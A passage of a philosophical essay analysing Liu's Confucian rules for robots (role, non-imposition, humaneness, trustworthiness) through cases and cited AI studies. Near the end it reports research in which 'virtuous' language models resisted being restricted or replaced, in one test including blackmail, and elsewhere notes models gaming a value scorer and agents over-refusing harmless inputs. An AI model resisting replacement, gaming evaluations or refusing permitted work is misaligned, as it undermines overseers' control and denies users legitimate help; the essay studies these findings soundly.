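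Even with perfect knowledge of each person's preferences, comparing them would be a problem, because my 8 and your 7 may come from different private scales. Adding up disvalues requires a common unit, while finding the largest requires only a common ranking. Suppose we know only that the all-night loss of heating is worse for the one resident than the shorter loss is for any of the ten. We could then replace the 8 with 80 without changing the order. A robot that minimises the largest disvalue would make the same choice as before, but one that minimises the total would switch, because 80 is more than 70. Putnam's partial ordering provides neither a common unit nor a common ranking, because it describes the preferences of one machine.

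Rankings alone won't produce a fair collective scale either. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a few modest conditions at once, including that no single person always gets their way.

Machine learning has made the scale easier to fill in. Developers of language models routinely ask people which of two answers is better and train a model to predict their choices. This can turn many judgements into numerical scores, and designers could use the same method for robot conduct. But a model trained on everyone's pooled choices again gives an average, with the same risk for the patient who refuses blood. Tong and colleagues' agent learns from its own misfortunes, so it needs no hand-written list of harms. But it has to assume that being trapped is about as bad for people as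 it is for the agent, and none of its tests requires it to choose between two people. Both methods help a robot estimate what people dislike, but its designers still have to decide how it should weigh one person's dislike against another's.

### When another option exists

The non-imposition rule applies only when the robot has another option, so its strictness depends on whether doing nothing counts as one. If it does, the robot nearly always has an alternative, and the rule becomes a nearly absolute ban on doing to people what they least want. Liu seems to want this, since she prefers inaction in such dilemmas. But when a robot nurse holds down a delirious patient to stop him pulling out his breathing tube, he may hate this more than anything else that day. The robot could do nothing instead, but the patient would die.

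Liu's explanation of the rule is more flexible than the rule. She says a robot should never inflict pain "without due cause", or take away a prized possession unless there are "overriding considerations". These exceptions would allow the nurse to act, but they also require the weighing of harms that the simple prohibition seemed to avoid. An engineer would have to define "due cause".

Time and effort also affect whether an alternative is available. A human nurse four minutes away may be no help to a patient who cannot breathe. In less urgent cases, the robot might avoid upsetting someone by giving up part of its task. But Liu puts the role first, which suggests that an alternative doesn't count as available if it conflicts with the robot's job. In that case, the rule only helps the robot choose between ways of doing its job, which protects people much less than a ban on doing the worst things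 to them.

### Robots and resistance to injustice

Liu thinks the non-imposition rule is more flexible than Asimov's First Law because it can cover evils other than injury. People may rank radical injustice as worse than possible physical harm. She says robots could conceivably take part in "insurgence against injustice and abuse", given the right role and ordering of preferences.

Liu's rule as written doesn't support her conclusion, because it concerns only what the robot inflicts. A robot that stays out of an uprising inflicts no injustice, but one that joins and injures a soldier does inflict an injury. However badly injustice ranks, the oppressor inflicts it, not the robot. To reach her conclusion, Liu would have to count the harms a robot fails to prevent. But then a robot passing an accident could no longer stand aside, as she says it should.

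Her ranking does support refusal. A robot ordered to drive families from their homes because of their religion would itself be inflicting the injustice. If people rank that as the worst thing on the scale, the robot must not do it if it can refuse. Requiring a robot to refuse is a much smaller demand than requiring it to join an uprising, and is much easier to defend.

Both sides in a civil war usually believe that they are fighting injustice. A robot could not use its programmed scale to tell which side was right, since the answer would depend on who had filled in the scale. It would fight for whichever side had written its preferences and assigned its role. Liu wanted to keep powerful robots within narrow roles, and making an exception for an armed uprising seems inconsistent with that aim.

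## Humaneness as a rule of helping and refusing

A robot that followed only the role rule and the non-imposition rule would do its job and avoid the worst harms to people. But it would have no particular reason to help someone who wanted to become a better person, and it might well help someone do wrong if the harm was mild. Liu's assistance rule, which she derives from *ren* (humaneness), covers both cases.

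### From many accounts of *ren* to two passages

Robots built on different answers Confucius gave about *ren* would behave quite differently. One built on ritual propriety (12.1) would have scrupulous manners, while one built on 17.6 would be respectful, lenient, trustworthy, diligent and beneficent, much like a model employee. Confucius also describes *ren* as loving people (12.22), but nobody knows how to build a robot that does that.

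Liu chose Analects 6.30 and 12.16, which are about helping others to succeed and to realise what is good in them. These passages suit a machine because they describe what a humane person does for others, and an engineer can at least observe whether a robot does the same. But in 6.30 the humane person starts from his own wish to be established, which a robot doesn't have, so only the second half of the saying applies to it.

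Liu then narrows *ren* again. Being "established" and "successful" sounds at least as much like getting on in the world as like moral growth, and teaching a neighbor to read plausibly helps him become established. Liu's first explanation of 6.30, aiding people "and other creatures" in their "quest for self-completion", is broad enough to include this. She uses 12.16 to restrict what one may help with, but the rule itself also omits the other creatures and replaces self-completion with moral improvement. That passage doesn't justify so large a change, because it gives the robot a reason not to help people with what is bad in them, but no reason to limit its help to moral matters. It is also about the *junzi* and doesn't contain the word *ren*.

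In her conclusion, Liu describes the humane robot more broadly than the rule does, as one that helps people do good deeds and build a better world. A robot that carried its owner's donations to a food bank would fit that description but perhaps not the rule. The difference may be small in practice, because most everyday help, such as a tutoring robot teaching reading, is already part of the robot's role.

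### An apology and a lie

In both the 2017 and 2023 versions, the assistance rule requires a robot to assist people in "their pursuit of moral improvement", unless that would violate the first two rules. (Liu joins these with "and", but presumably means that the exception applies if either would be violated.) The rule also requires the robot to refuse assistance when people's projects "would bring out their evil qualities or produce immorality". The robot helps only when asked, so that it never decides by itself what would be good for someone.

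Suppose a man missed his sister's wedding because he was drunk, and now asks his home robot to help him apologise. The robot's duty depends on this explicit request. If he had only moped about the house, it would have had no duty to suggest an apology. Apologising to someone he has wronged is a fairly clear case of moral improvement, so the robot must help unless one of the two exceptions applies. If its main job is to look after the man's elderly father, and the father needs lifting out of the bath, the apology has to wait. If the sister has said that she never wants to hear from her brother again, a letter might be very unwelcome, and the robot should not help him send one. It could still help him work out what he would say to her.

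An hour later he loses his nerve and asks the robot to write that he was in hospital with appendicitis. The lie would deceive his sister and let him avoid facing what he did, so the robot must refuse. Liu's wording gives no exceptions to this duty. But if the robot's job description included writing whatever letters its owner dictated, refusing would conflict with its role, and the wording leaves it unclear which takes priority.

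The hospital story fails both of Liu's tests for refusal, but a project can fail just one. The man might ask the robot to forward a charity appeal to his relatives without realising that the charity is a fraud. This would produce immorality without bringing out anything evil in him. Or he might dictate a vicious letter to his sister that he intends to burn, which could feed his spite without wronging her. *Analects* 12.16 supports only the test of character, since it concerns people's bad qualities. Liu adds the test of results, presumably because she also wants a safeguard against people who use robots for "their evil aims".

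This safeguard is limited because the robot withholds its own help but doesn't have to warn the sister or stop the man from writing the lie himself.

### What the robot has to judge

The wedding case is easy because the reader knows what the man wants, but the robot may not. Perhaps he only wants to apologise because his sister used to lend him money, and he would word that request in exactly the same way. He could also get the lie in pieces, by asking which hospitals are near the wedding venue, then how long patients usually stay in after an appendix operation, and then for help with a letter in a short story he is writing. Each request is harmless, so a robot that judged them one at a time would help with the whole deception. Liu's rule is about people's projects, and the robot can only recognise a project if it remembers and connects its user's requests.

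A simple ban on helping with deception wouldn't work either. In discussing trustworthiness, Liu says that lying is sometimes more virtuous. A woman with dementia might ask every evening where her husband is, although he died ten years ago, and her daughter might ask the care robot to answer that he is still at work. Some carers would do this out of kindness, and others would think it disrespectful. The robot would have to decide whether the daughter's project is immoral without any help from the rule.

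The robot also has to decide how much to do. If it writes the whole apology, the sister gets a good letter but the man is no better for it. Open Forum's *Negotiating the morality of human-robot relations* describes an approach called Virtuous Robotics, in which the technology works like a mirror and makes users more aware of what they are doing. Such a robot might ask the man how he thinks his sister felt when she saw his empty chair, and leave the writing to him. This seems closer to 12.16, where the good is already in the person and the *junzi* helps to complete it. Liu's word "assistance" covers both kinds of help.

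Liu lets people decide what moral improvement to pursue, but their own opinion can't be the only test of what counts as improvement. A father who believes that beatings build character might sincerely ask for help in becoming stricter, which he sees as self-improvement. A robot that refuses him has judged what is good for him and his children, which the rule that people must ask first was meant to prevent. The user decides whether to ask, but the robot, or whoever trained it, still decides whether what he asks for is good. Wu Tongli complained, in 侯's summary, that Liu had reduced half of *ren* to asking permission before doing good, but judging what is good is harder than asking permission.

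Liu's rule doesn't settle what a robot should do when a person's own requests conflict. The man who missed the wedding might ask the robot at eight o'clock to lock away the whisky and keep it locked whatever he says later, then order it at eleven to open the cabinet. Both instructions are explicit, but only the first is an attempt to improve. A robot that keeps the cabinet shut is loyal to that attempt, but it also overrules an adult's decision about his own whisky. I suspect most people who made the first request would want the robot to keep the cabinet locked, at least for one evening.

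To defend letting the robot judge what is evil, Liu could reuse her argument for the negative golden rule, that people agree more about what they don't want than about what they do. They probably also agree more about flagrant wrongdoing than about the good life. That agreement is enough for fraud and assault, but it helps much less when a teenager asks the family robot to keep her parents from finding out that she no longer believes in their religion.

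The robot needs a source for the standard it applies in a case like the teenager's. One of the four topics in Liu's survey is whether robots should obey orders that violate moral principles, but that question presupposes that everyone knows which orders those are. "Human-in-the-loop", a phrase in the title of Liu's 2022 paper on care robots, usually means that a person checks or makes a machine's difficult decisions. In the teenager's home, that person might be one of her parents, or a stranger at the manufacturer who would have to read her messages.

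Liu's main answer is the databank of what virtuous people have done or would do. The *Analects* suggests that such a databank would be hard to fill. Liu cites 4.3, where Confucius says that only humane people are capable of loving and loathing others. On a natural reading, it takes *ren* to see properly what is good and bad in people, so the examples in the databank ought to come from people who have it. But Confucius hardly ever accepted that anyone had it. In 6.7 he says that Yan Hui, his prize student, could keep to it for three months, and the others for a day or a month at most. By that standard the databank would be nearly empty. Designers would have to use examples from ordinarily decent people, which are probably good enough for recognising a fraud.

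### Why the central virtue gives way

Liu calls *ren* the "core virtue" of Confucius's teaching and the "most essential feature" to build into robots. Yet the duty to help, the most distinctive thing she takes from *ren*, gives way to both of the other original rules, so her robot could set that duty aside to finish the laundry. In *Analects* 4.5, by contrast, Confucius says that the *junzi* does not abandon *ren* even for the length of a meal or in moments of haste.

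The story of Ziwen makes the order look even stranger. In Analects 5.19, Confucius calls this prime minister loyal but declines to call him humane, so Ziwen could evidently be a model of loyalty and still fall short of the higher virtue.

Liu would answer that putting the role first is safer, which was her original reason for doing so. A nursing robot that put moral improvement first might leave a patient unattended while it helped a visitor become less irritable with his wife. She can also point out that the duty to refuse can't be overridden, and that it fits *Analects* 4.4, where Confucius says that a person devoted to *ren* does nothing bad.

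The passages Liu passed over offer a better answer. In 13.19 Confucius explains *ren* as respectfulness, reverence in one's work and loyalty to others, and in 17.6 he includes trustworthiness. A robot that follows Liu's other rules therefore already practises a good part of *ren*, and the assistance rule only has to supply the rest. Liu doesn't argue this herself, and it works better for the seven rules of 2023 than for the three of 2017. It still doesn't justify putting the laundry before helping someone. If a man who is trying to stop drinking asks his robot to sit with him for an hour, the robot should do that before it washes the sheets. Liu could allow for this by letting help give way only to urgent duties.

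### The objection from feeling

Mencius thought compassion was the beginning of *ren*. Liu settles for "functional ethics", in which a robot needs the right principles but not the feelings. Leaving out the feelings is a bigger concession for *ren* than for loyalty, because humaneness without feeling is close to a contradiction, whereas an official can do his duty coldly.

Fu Changzhen (付长珍), a philosopher at East China Normal University in Shanghai, thinks that feeling separates people from robots. In a 2019 article that 侯 summarises, she argues that people's sense of responsibility is grounded in their capacity for empathy, while a robot's emotions would probably be mere reactions to situations. A robot could respond to someone's grief, but unlike a person, it would have no natural feeling of its own. Fu was writing about robots in general, not Liu's rules, but her argument applies to any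 robot that is supposed to be humane without feeling anything.

Fu develops the Confucian side of this in *见与未见* (*Seeing and Unseen*; 付, 2026). Her main example is a conversation in the *Mencius*. King Xuan of Qi could not bear the sight of a trembling ox on its way to slaughter and ordered his men to use a sheep instead. Mencius asks what difference there is between an ox and a sheep if both are innocent, then explains that the king had seen the ox but not the sheep. Fu interprets this seeing as a bodily encounter that sets off compassion and turns an abstract *ren* into a feeling that can start an action. She concludes that emotion in AI should arise in the course of perceiving and acting, rather than being an "inference module" or a system of labels. This is more hopeful about machines than her 2019 position, since she now offers Confucian ethics as a model for AI with a body, but she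 wants a model without rules, unlike Liu's.

*Too Perfect to Be Like a Human* (2025), an article on AI in health care, argues that caring AI only simulates emotional exchanges and lacks both authentic emotions and a virtuous character. It draws on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters and produces sensible replies without understanding any of them.

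If all this is right, how much it damages the assistance rule depends on what the feeling was for. In Mencius's examples, compassion makes people notice suffering and act on it without being asked. Liu's robot waits for a request, so it has less need of a feeling to prompt it, but it also misses suffering that nobody mentions. The story of the ox shows a drawback of feeling, since the king's compassion saved the animal in front of him and did nothing for the sheep. When the man asks for help with his hospital story, his sister is absent, like the sheep. A friend sitting beside him might feel so sorry for him that she helped with the lie, while a robot that gave equal weight to people who were not in the room would refuse.

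The objection is stronger where people want the feeling itself, which no rule about assistance can supply. A dying patient who asks a robot to help her make peace with her brother may get excellent advice and still want someone to share her sorrow.

Liu has also addressed feeling, and Seok (2024) notes in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* that she proposed an affective structure for robots in 2021. Seok leaves open whether a machine could learn the "inner dedication" of the Confucian heart-mind. If it could not, a robot might follow the assistance rule perfectly without possessing *ren*, and Liu's claim that it would be "a humane robot" would be true only of its behavior.

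### Humaneness as a goal for designers

Mencius consoles the king by telling him that sparing the ox was *renshu*, a "benevolent art" or technique. The phrase later became a motto of Chinese medicine, and Chen and Cheng (2024), in *“仁術”概念與“仁”的價值實現*, apply it to healthcare robots. In their account, *ren* is the source of the art and determines its purpose. They say the robots' designers should put values first, pay attention to what medical staff actually do, and consider the health of the public as well as of the individual patient.

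Chen and Cheng use *ren* differently from Liu. A hospital robot that lifts patients out of bed will seldom be asked to help someone improve morally, so the first half of Liu's rule would hardly ever apply to it. Designers who followed Chen and Cheng would apply *ren* before the robot is built. They might ask whether it would give nurses more time to talk to patients or merely let the hospital employ fewer nurses, and whether poorer hospitals could afford it. The proposal also largely avoids the objection from feeling, because it requires compassion from the designers and staff, who are capable of it, rather than from the robot. But it has no rule for what the robot should do if a relative asks it to help alter a patient's will. A hospital could reasonably use both, with Chen and Cheng's goals as the basis for deciding what to build and Liu's duty of refusal as a rule for the finished robot.

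The medical tradition also tends towards paternalism, which Liu's rule was designed to avoid. 王 (2009), *醫乃仁術*, a study of what the motto means for doctors and patients, describes an ideal doctor who treats every patient like his closest kin. One famous physician, Zhu Zhenheng, did not wait for the destitute to send for him, and took medicine to them even if they lived a hundred *li* (roughly fifty kilometres) away. But a doctor who loves his patients like family may also do what he thinks best for them whatever they want, and 王 finds traces of this paternalism throughout the tradition. Liu's robot cannot be paternalistic in this way, because it offers moral help only when someone asks. For the same reason, it cannot take help to people who have not asked for it, as Zhu did.

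Chen and Cheng's designers, by contrast, make their choices before any patient has asked for anything, which is sometimes an advantage. *Too Perfect to Be Like a Human* warns that robot carers may weaken the family's sense of responsibility for its elderly members. For example, a busy son might ask his mother's robot to chat with her every evening so that he doesn't have to ring her. Liu's robot would not refuse, because the request isn't evil enough and keeping her company is its job. A designer who had thought about the robot's purpose could have it remind the son to ring her as well.

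## The added rules and what happens when rules conflict

A robot that followed only the three rules of 2017 could still lie, talk down to people and carry out its instructions without regard for the situation. The four rules that Liu added in 2023 are meant to prevent this by requiring a robot to be trustworthy, flexible, humble and respectful. They also raise the number of pairs of rules that can conflict from three to twenty-one, and Liu says which rule takes priority in only a few of them.

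### Why a trustworthy robot may lie

The first added rule requires a robot to "speak and act in a trustworthy way". It comes from *xin* (trustworthiness), which Confucius names together with loyalty as a first principle in *Analects* 9.25. Liu regards it as a safeguard, because people must be able to rely on robots to do their assigned tasks, behave as expected and not deceive anyone.

For comparison, Liu gives a simpler rule, under which a robot must never lie and must always give truthful answers. Kant thought lying was wrong whatever the consequences, but Liu thinks it is sometimes more virtuous than telling the truth. Suppose a violent man rings the doorbell and asks his former wife's home robot whether she is in. Under the simpler rule, the robot has to answer truthfully, whereas a person who never lies could at least decline to reply. Liu's robot can tell him she is away, as a decent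 friend would.

Allowing some lies makes a robot's honesty harder to check, because anyone can search a transcript for false statements, but deciding whether a lie was a trustworthy one takes judgement. A robot that may lie out of kindness is also harder to believe. A patient who asks whether his scan was clear has little reason to trust a "yes" if he knows the robot might say it to spare his feelings. The damage would spread further than that of one friend's white lies, because a manufacturer would install the same policy in every robot it sold. A sensible compromise would allow lies only to people who threaten someone, or lies that the user has agreed to in advance, as the woman could agree to this one. Liu doesn't set such a limit, and leaves the robot to learn from what trustworthy people do.

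### Righteousness as doing what suits the situation

The flexibility rule comes from *yi* (righteousness). Liu points out that the Chinese word sounds the same as the word for "appropriateness", a connection early Confucian texts already make, and infers that a righteous person does what is appropriate in the situation. This takes thought, so she calls *yi* an intellectual virtue. She also cites *Analects* 4.10, where the *junzi* is not for or against anything absolutely but goes with what is right. Her robot must therefore assess each situation flexibly and make the decision "most appropriate" to it.

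This rule is hard to object to, mainly because it contains so little. It would not help a robot work out what is appropriate, and a robot that could already do so would not need it. Liu quotes another saying that could have given the rule more content, *Analects* 4.16, in which the *junzi* is concerned with righteousness and the petty person with profit. Under a rule based on that contrast, a home robot should not recommend its manufacturer's expensive new battery when the old one works well. Engineers could test for this, and buyers would probably welcome it.

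### Humility, respect and the missing virtue

The next two rules require a robot to be humble in demeanour and speech, "respect the task at hand", and be respectful to whoever it is talking to. Liu takes humility (*gong*) and respectfulness (*jing*) to be the basis of ritual propriety, and notes that Mencius counted them among the natural beginnings of virtue. Robots that followed these rules would not curse and would never be "flippant, insolent, dismissive, or defiant".

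The last of those adjectives is hard to reconcile with the assistance rule, which requires a robot to refuse to help with wrongdoing. A user whose robot has just refused him may well find it defiant. Passage 4.18, one of those Liu cites for respectfulness, says children should remonstrate gently with their parents and, if the parents won't listen, remain respectful and not go against them. A robot could copy the gentle tone, but if it also gave way as the children do, it would end up helping with a fraud it had objected to.

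Passage 4.18 is about filial piety, the devotion of children to their parents. Liu leaves filial piety out of her code, although she acknowledges that family ethics is at the core of Confucianism. She thinks it belongs to the natural human family, and that a robot does not acquire a child's duties by living in a household. The other rules already cover much of what filial piety involves, such as loyalty and respect.

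Her strongest reason is the danger of an exclusive bond between a robot and its makers. In a notorious passage of the *Analects* (13.18), a governor boasts of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that where he comes from, fathers cover up for their sons and sons for their fathers. A robot with that kind of loyalty to its manufacturer would hide a fault in the brakes, even though many people sympathise with a son who protects his father.

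Omitting filial piety still creates a problem, because in *Analects* 1.2 a disciple calls it the root of *ren*, and people first learn to care for others at home. A robot doesn't grow up in a family, so it needs another way to learn this. It will also work for families who care a great deal about filial piety. A care robot that doesn't understand why a daughter feels ashamed of leaving her father in a home will probably say the wrong thing to her. Designers who leave the duty out of the robot's own code still need to teach it what the duty means to people.

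### Learning from virtuous people

Rules as open as "be trustworthy" only work if the robot has further guidance, which in Liu's hybrid design comes from the databank of virtuous conduct. In a new situation, the robot is supposed to look at what trustworthy people did in earlier situations and use those examples to work out how to act.

Liu admits that collecting the examples would be daunting, but deciding which ones apply to a new case may be harder. Suppose the databank contains a nurse who told a frightened child that an injection wouldn't hurt, and a doctor who told a calm adult the truth about a tumour. A frightened adult now asks the robot whether tomorrow's operation will hurt. The robot should follow the nurse's example if fear is what matters, but the doctor's if age is. It has to know which features of a case are morally important before it can use the databank, and this is a large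 part of what it was supposed to learn from the examples.

Language models have made both problems look more manageable. Developers train them on an enormous amount of writing, including many descriptions of decent and indecent behavior, and can then adjust them with fairly few examples. One model can write these examples for another, so they no longer have to come from observing sages.

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how far such examples generalise. They started with a small language model that they had trained only to be helpful, so it would readily assist with harmful requests. A larger model then revised harmful answers to fit a written set of principles, called a constitution. They wrote four constitutions, based on utilitarian and similar theories, Kant's ethics, Aristotle's virtues, and the idea that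 AI should be subordinate to humans, and trained a separate copy of the small model for each.

The researchers trained some copies on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 revised answers about only one kind of misconduct, either harassment or illegal acts. These copies still became significantly safer across a broad range of harmful requests, including kinds the researchers had filtered out of the training set. Their answers also reflected the moral outlook of their training examples, so the copy trained on utilitarian examples agreed more with utilitarian statements than with Kantian ones.

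This is roughly what Liu hoped a robot could do with its databank, and it took a thousand examples. But none of the four constitutions was Confucian, and they did not generalise equally well. Del Pinal and colleagues suspect that this training mostly brings out characters a model has already learned from its pretraining text, and that an outlook rare in that text would produce less predictable behaviour in new situations. The text certainly includes material about the *junzi*, but there may not be enough for a model to work out how one would behave as a hospital porter. An experiment with a fifth, Confucian constitution could test this.

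Researchers have tried telling language models to be Confucian. In *PICACO*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) defined Confucianism as a combination of benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, four values from a psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz. They gave models 800 test prompts and had another model score how well the answers reflected the four values, from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 3.41 with no instruction about values to 3.31 when it was told to follow them, and the smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B's fell from 3.29 to 3.16. The scores rose to 3.79 and 3.47 when the researchers used an automatic method that repeatedly rewrote the instruction and kept the versions that worked best.

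These were weak models by 2026 standards, and the plain instruction worked much better on o4-mini, a newer model that reasons before it answers. A more lasting worry is that some answers scored highly for individual values by merely mentioning them by name, while having little to do with the question. Jiang and colleagues call this fake alignment and adjusted their scores to penalise it. The choice of values is also questionable. Di Toro quotes *Analects* 13.23, in which the noble person is in harmony with others but does not conform, so a test that rewards conformity partly measures a trait Confucius attributed to petty people.

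Other projects are Confucian mainly in name. *AIT Academy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises a training course for AI agents around the Six Arts of ancient Chinese education. The art of archery, for example, becomes the detection of security threats. The course improved agents' security scores by 15.9 points, but it doesn't train loyalty, reciprocity or *ren*. Agents with too much security training also came to see threats in harmless inputs. A robot whose databank consisted mostly of refusals might similarly treat every odd request as a crime.

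### Which rule comes first

Even a well-trained robot needs a way to resolve conflicts between its rules. Liu puts the role first and makes the duty to help give way, but she offers little other guidance. She doesn't rank the four added rules against one another or against the other rules.

The flexibility rule fits badly with any fixed order. Suppose a library robot has the job of clearing the reading room at nine o'clock, and an old man asks to wait inside, out of the pouring rain, for a bus that comes at ten past. If flexibility operates only within the role, the robot politely shows him out and perhaps lends him an umbrella. If flexibility can also adjust the role, the robot lets him stay. Liu's conclusion supports both readings. She writes that any other decision the robot makes "cannot violate its duty", and a few sentences later that it "would not be bound by inviolable commands to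 act".

Her own verdicts don't rank a robot's role and its reluctance to inflict harm in a fixed order either. She thinks a robot driving a runaway trolley should divert it towards one person to save five, because that is its duty as the driver. But she also thinks no robot should push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, "no matter what its role is", although the robot in her example is a safety inspector whose job presumably includes preventing accidents. Both verdicts are plausible, but a robot that always put its role first could reach the second only if its job description ruled out pushing people.

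### The night log

The order matters most when the role itself requires something wrong. Suppose a care home manager has a robot keep the night log and tells it to record a check on every resident every two hours, whether or not anyone made one. One night the staff stay in the office. A woman falls at two o'clock and lies on the floor until six, and the robot now has to fill in the entries for two and four.

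The role rule requires the robot to enter the checks, and the rule about respecting the task at hand mildly supports doing so. The non-imposition rule is not much help, because although the woman's family would hate to learn that the log was false, this would hardly be the worst thing that could happen to them. Trustworthiness supports both choices, since the manager is counting on the robot to complete the log and the family is counting on the log to be true. The flexibility rule presumably favors an honest log, at least for anyone who already thinks honesty is appropriate here. The assistance rule requires the robot to refuse, because the manager is trying to conceal neglect.

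Liu's text supports both outcomes. The robot must enter the false checks if "first and foremost" gives the role rule priority, but it must leave the entries blank if the duty to refuse has no exceptions. Liu could also reply that a role is a moral assignment, so falsifying records was never part of it. This gives the right answer, but the robot would have to judge whether each part of its job is moral before doing it, so the role rule would no longer come first in practice.

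When a robot's role conflicts with its duty to refuse evil aims, refusal is the better outcome. If the role came first, people could get around that duty by writing evil aims into the job description, and the people who write job descriptions have the most power over the robot.

The *Analects* would support changing the order. In 1.13, which Liu cites, a disciple makes trustworthiness depend on righteousness, and in 17.23 Confucius says that the *junzi* puts righteousness highest of all. Putting the whole flexibility rule first would go too far, since a robot could then abandon its job whenever it thought something else was more fitting. It would be safer for the robot to refuse plain wrongdoing first, then fulfil its role, using its flexibility to decide how. Under this order, the care-home robot would leave the entries blank and carry on with the rest of the log. The library robot would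 probably have to send the old man out into the rain, unless its job description allowed it some discretion.

### A robot with adjustable virtues

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, built a system that does specify when a robot may break a rule. It has the parts Liu asks for: rules, a store of expert judgements and a character. However, it isn't Confucian and exists only as a simulation.

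The simulated robot reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. He puts off the reminder, then says he will take the medicine, but doesn't. The robot can report this to a care worker, record it in a log that staff review a few times a week, or remind him again. Its two rules are to obey the resident's instructions and to report him if he acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine.

For each option, the robot first checks whether it would break a rule. It then estimates the effect on the resident's wellbeing and autonomy. Obeying him scores 1 for autonomy, recording the missed dose scores 0.5, each further reminder subtracts another 0.1, and reporting him scores −0.7. Next, the robot finds the three most similar cases in its store, which contains the opinions of one practitioner with more than ten years' experience of elder care. If those cases support breaking the rule, the robot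 checks the result against its character, which consists of three settings: how much it values autonomy, how much it values wellbeing, and how much risk it will accept. It breaks the rule only if the result is also acceptable under all three.

Ramanayake and Nallur tried four characters in six versions of the dilemma, which differed in how important the medicine was and how many doses the resident had already missed. The table shows what the robots eventually did in three of those versions.

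| Character | Painkiller, no earlier misses | Painkiller, two earlier misses | Insulin, no earlier misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values autonomy, avoids risk | keeps reminding | keeps reminding | reports at once |
| Values autonomy, accepts risk | reminds, then records | reminds, then records | reports at once |
| Moderate on all three | reminds, then records | keeps reminding | reports at once |
| Values wellbeing, accepts risk | reminds, then reports | reports at once | reports at once |

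A robot's character mattered when a missed dose was minor but not when it could be fatal, because in the potentially fatal situations the expert's cases agreed with the rule. Two ethicists rated each robot in each version from 1 to 5, and 47 of the 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The other was a 2 for the moderate robot, which kept pestering a man about his painkillers. One ethicist thought the robots that strongly valued autonomy should sometimes have overruled the expert, as their character would suggest.

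Liu could adopt this arrangement without changing much. The role rule would be the default, and the robot could depart from it only when the databank contained examples of good people doing so in similar cases. In the care home, the robot would look for nurses whose manager had told them to falsify a record, and the virtuous ones would have refused. This answer depends on who supplied the examples. Ramanayake and Nallur relied on a single practitioner, and if that person had worked for years in homes where everyone filled in the checks afterwards, the robot would do the same.

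Their design also lets each care home choose its robot's character. This fits Liu's 2022 argument, as Di Toro reports it, that the Confucian idea of harmony leaves room for robots to be as ethically diverse as people are. A home could reasonably choose how often its robot reminds people about painkillers, but it should not be able to choose whether the robot falsifies records, so the duty to refuse would have to stay outside the adjustable settings.

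### What it costs to let a robot refuse

A robot that may refuse its assigned role is harder to misuse but harder to control. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) measured both effects in language models in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*. They trained some models on a "Virtuous" constitution, based on Aristotle, which encourages autonomy, excellence and a sense of self-worth. They trained others on a "Subordinate" constitution, which is quite close to the role rule because it promotes obedience and accepting one's assigned function.

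The subordinate models were the least inclined to seek power or resist human control, but also the most willing to help with things like harassment, cybercrime and weapons. The virtuous models refused such requests more reliably but were more inclined to resist people who tried to restrict or replace them. The pattern held when the researchers tested larger models in simulated jobs. This suggests that Liu was right to see a role as a restraint on powerful machines, but also that obedience to a role does little to prevent harm when the person who assigns it has bad intentions.

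The conflict may be milder for a Confucian robot. In one of the tests, a model learned from its inbox that the organisation planned to replace it or limit its powers. The score counted any action against the plan, including blackmail, arguing and asking the organisation to reconsider. Confucius expected a loyal minister to argue or ask for reconsideration, so some of what Del Pinal and colleagues scored as dangerous would be ordinary loyalty in the *Analects*. Their virtuous models also learned to value their own independence, which none of Liu's seven rules encourages. A model trained to be humble, keep to its role and refuse only plain wrongdoing might be both safer to control and harder to misuse. This is a guess, but researchers could check it with the same tests.

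### Asking the public

Liu's public survey takes a different approach to conflicts between virtues by asking people which virtue they consider more important. The pairs are loyalty and humaneness, honesty and loyalty, and obedience and righteousness. The survey is anonymous, has no right answers, and comes in three languages to capture cultural differences.

The section on assisted suicide is about whether a robot may bend the law when its owner wants to die. The one on honesty is about whether a robot should hide its owner's lawbreaking, or tell a white lie to spare the owner distress. The section on rescue covers whether age, gender, social status, merit, the number of victims or their chance of survival should determine whom a robot saves first. The last section, which is closest to the night log, is about disaster-response robots whose own standard of right and wrong conflicts with the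 law or with a direct order, sometimes when there is no time to consult a supervisor.

In December 2022 Liu presented her paper on care robots at a social robotics conference in Florence. According to its abstract, the paper presents a "partial result" of the survey and explains how Confucian virtues can meet people's expectations of care robots. The abstract doesn't give the number of respondents or any findings, and the California State University, Fullerton site that hosts the survey has not posted results. Neither source therefore shows how people rank loyalty against humaneness, or whether Chinese and English speakers differ.

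The humans in the loop here are mainly the respondents, not supervisors. According to California State University, Fullerton, robots trained on their answers would learn to "act and think like humans do". This is an odd aim for Liu, who wrote a year later that designers should not make robots just like us, "with all our human foibles and moral failings". If most respondents wanted the robot to cover up its owner's crime, it would learn to do so from the public poll, but presumably not from a databank of virtuous conduct.

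In *Analects* 13.24, Zigong asks what to think of a man whom everyone in the village likes. Confucius replies that this isn't enough, and that it would be better if the good villagers liked him and the bad ones disliked him. By that standard, Liu would need to know something about her respondents' characters before she trained a robot on their answers, and she can't learn that from an anonymous survey.

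## How the Confucian rules compare with Asimov's laws

Liu defends her rules mainly by applying four codes for robots (Asimov's laws, a pair of Kantian rules, a utilitarian rule and her own Confucian code) to two emergencies. She concludes that the Confucian code is the best. Asimov's laws fail most obviously, because they sometimes forbid everything the robot could do.

### When every option harms someone

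Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. When every option harms someone, the robot breaks the law whatever it does, and the law doesn't rank the breaches. Liu thinks this leaves the robot "in a bind with no ethical guidance".

Liu is right that the First Law is incomplete, but a small amendment would complete it. Asimov could have put the ban on injuring people above the ban on letting them come to harm. His robot would then never injure one person to save others, which is close to what Liu wants from most robots. Or he could have told it to do the least harm overall, which would have made it a utilitarian. Liu's objection doesn't establish which amendment is better.

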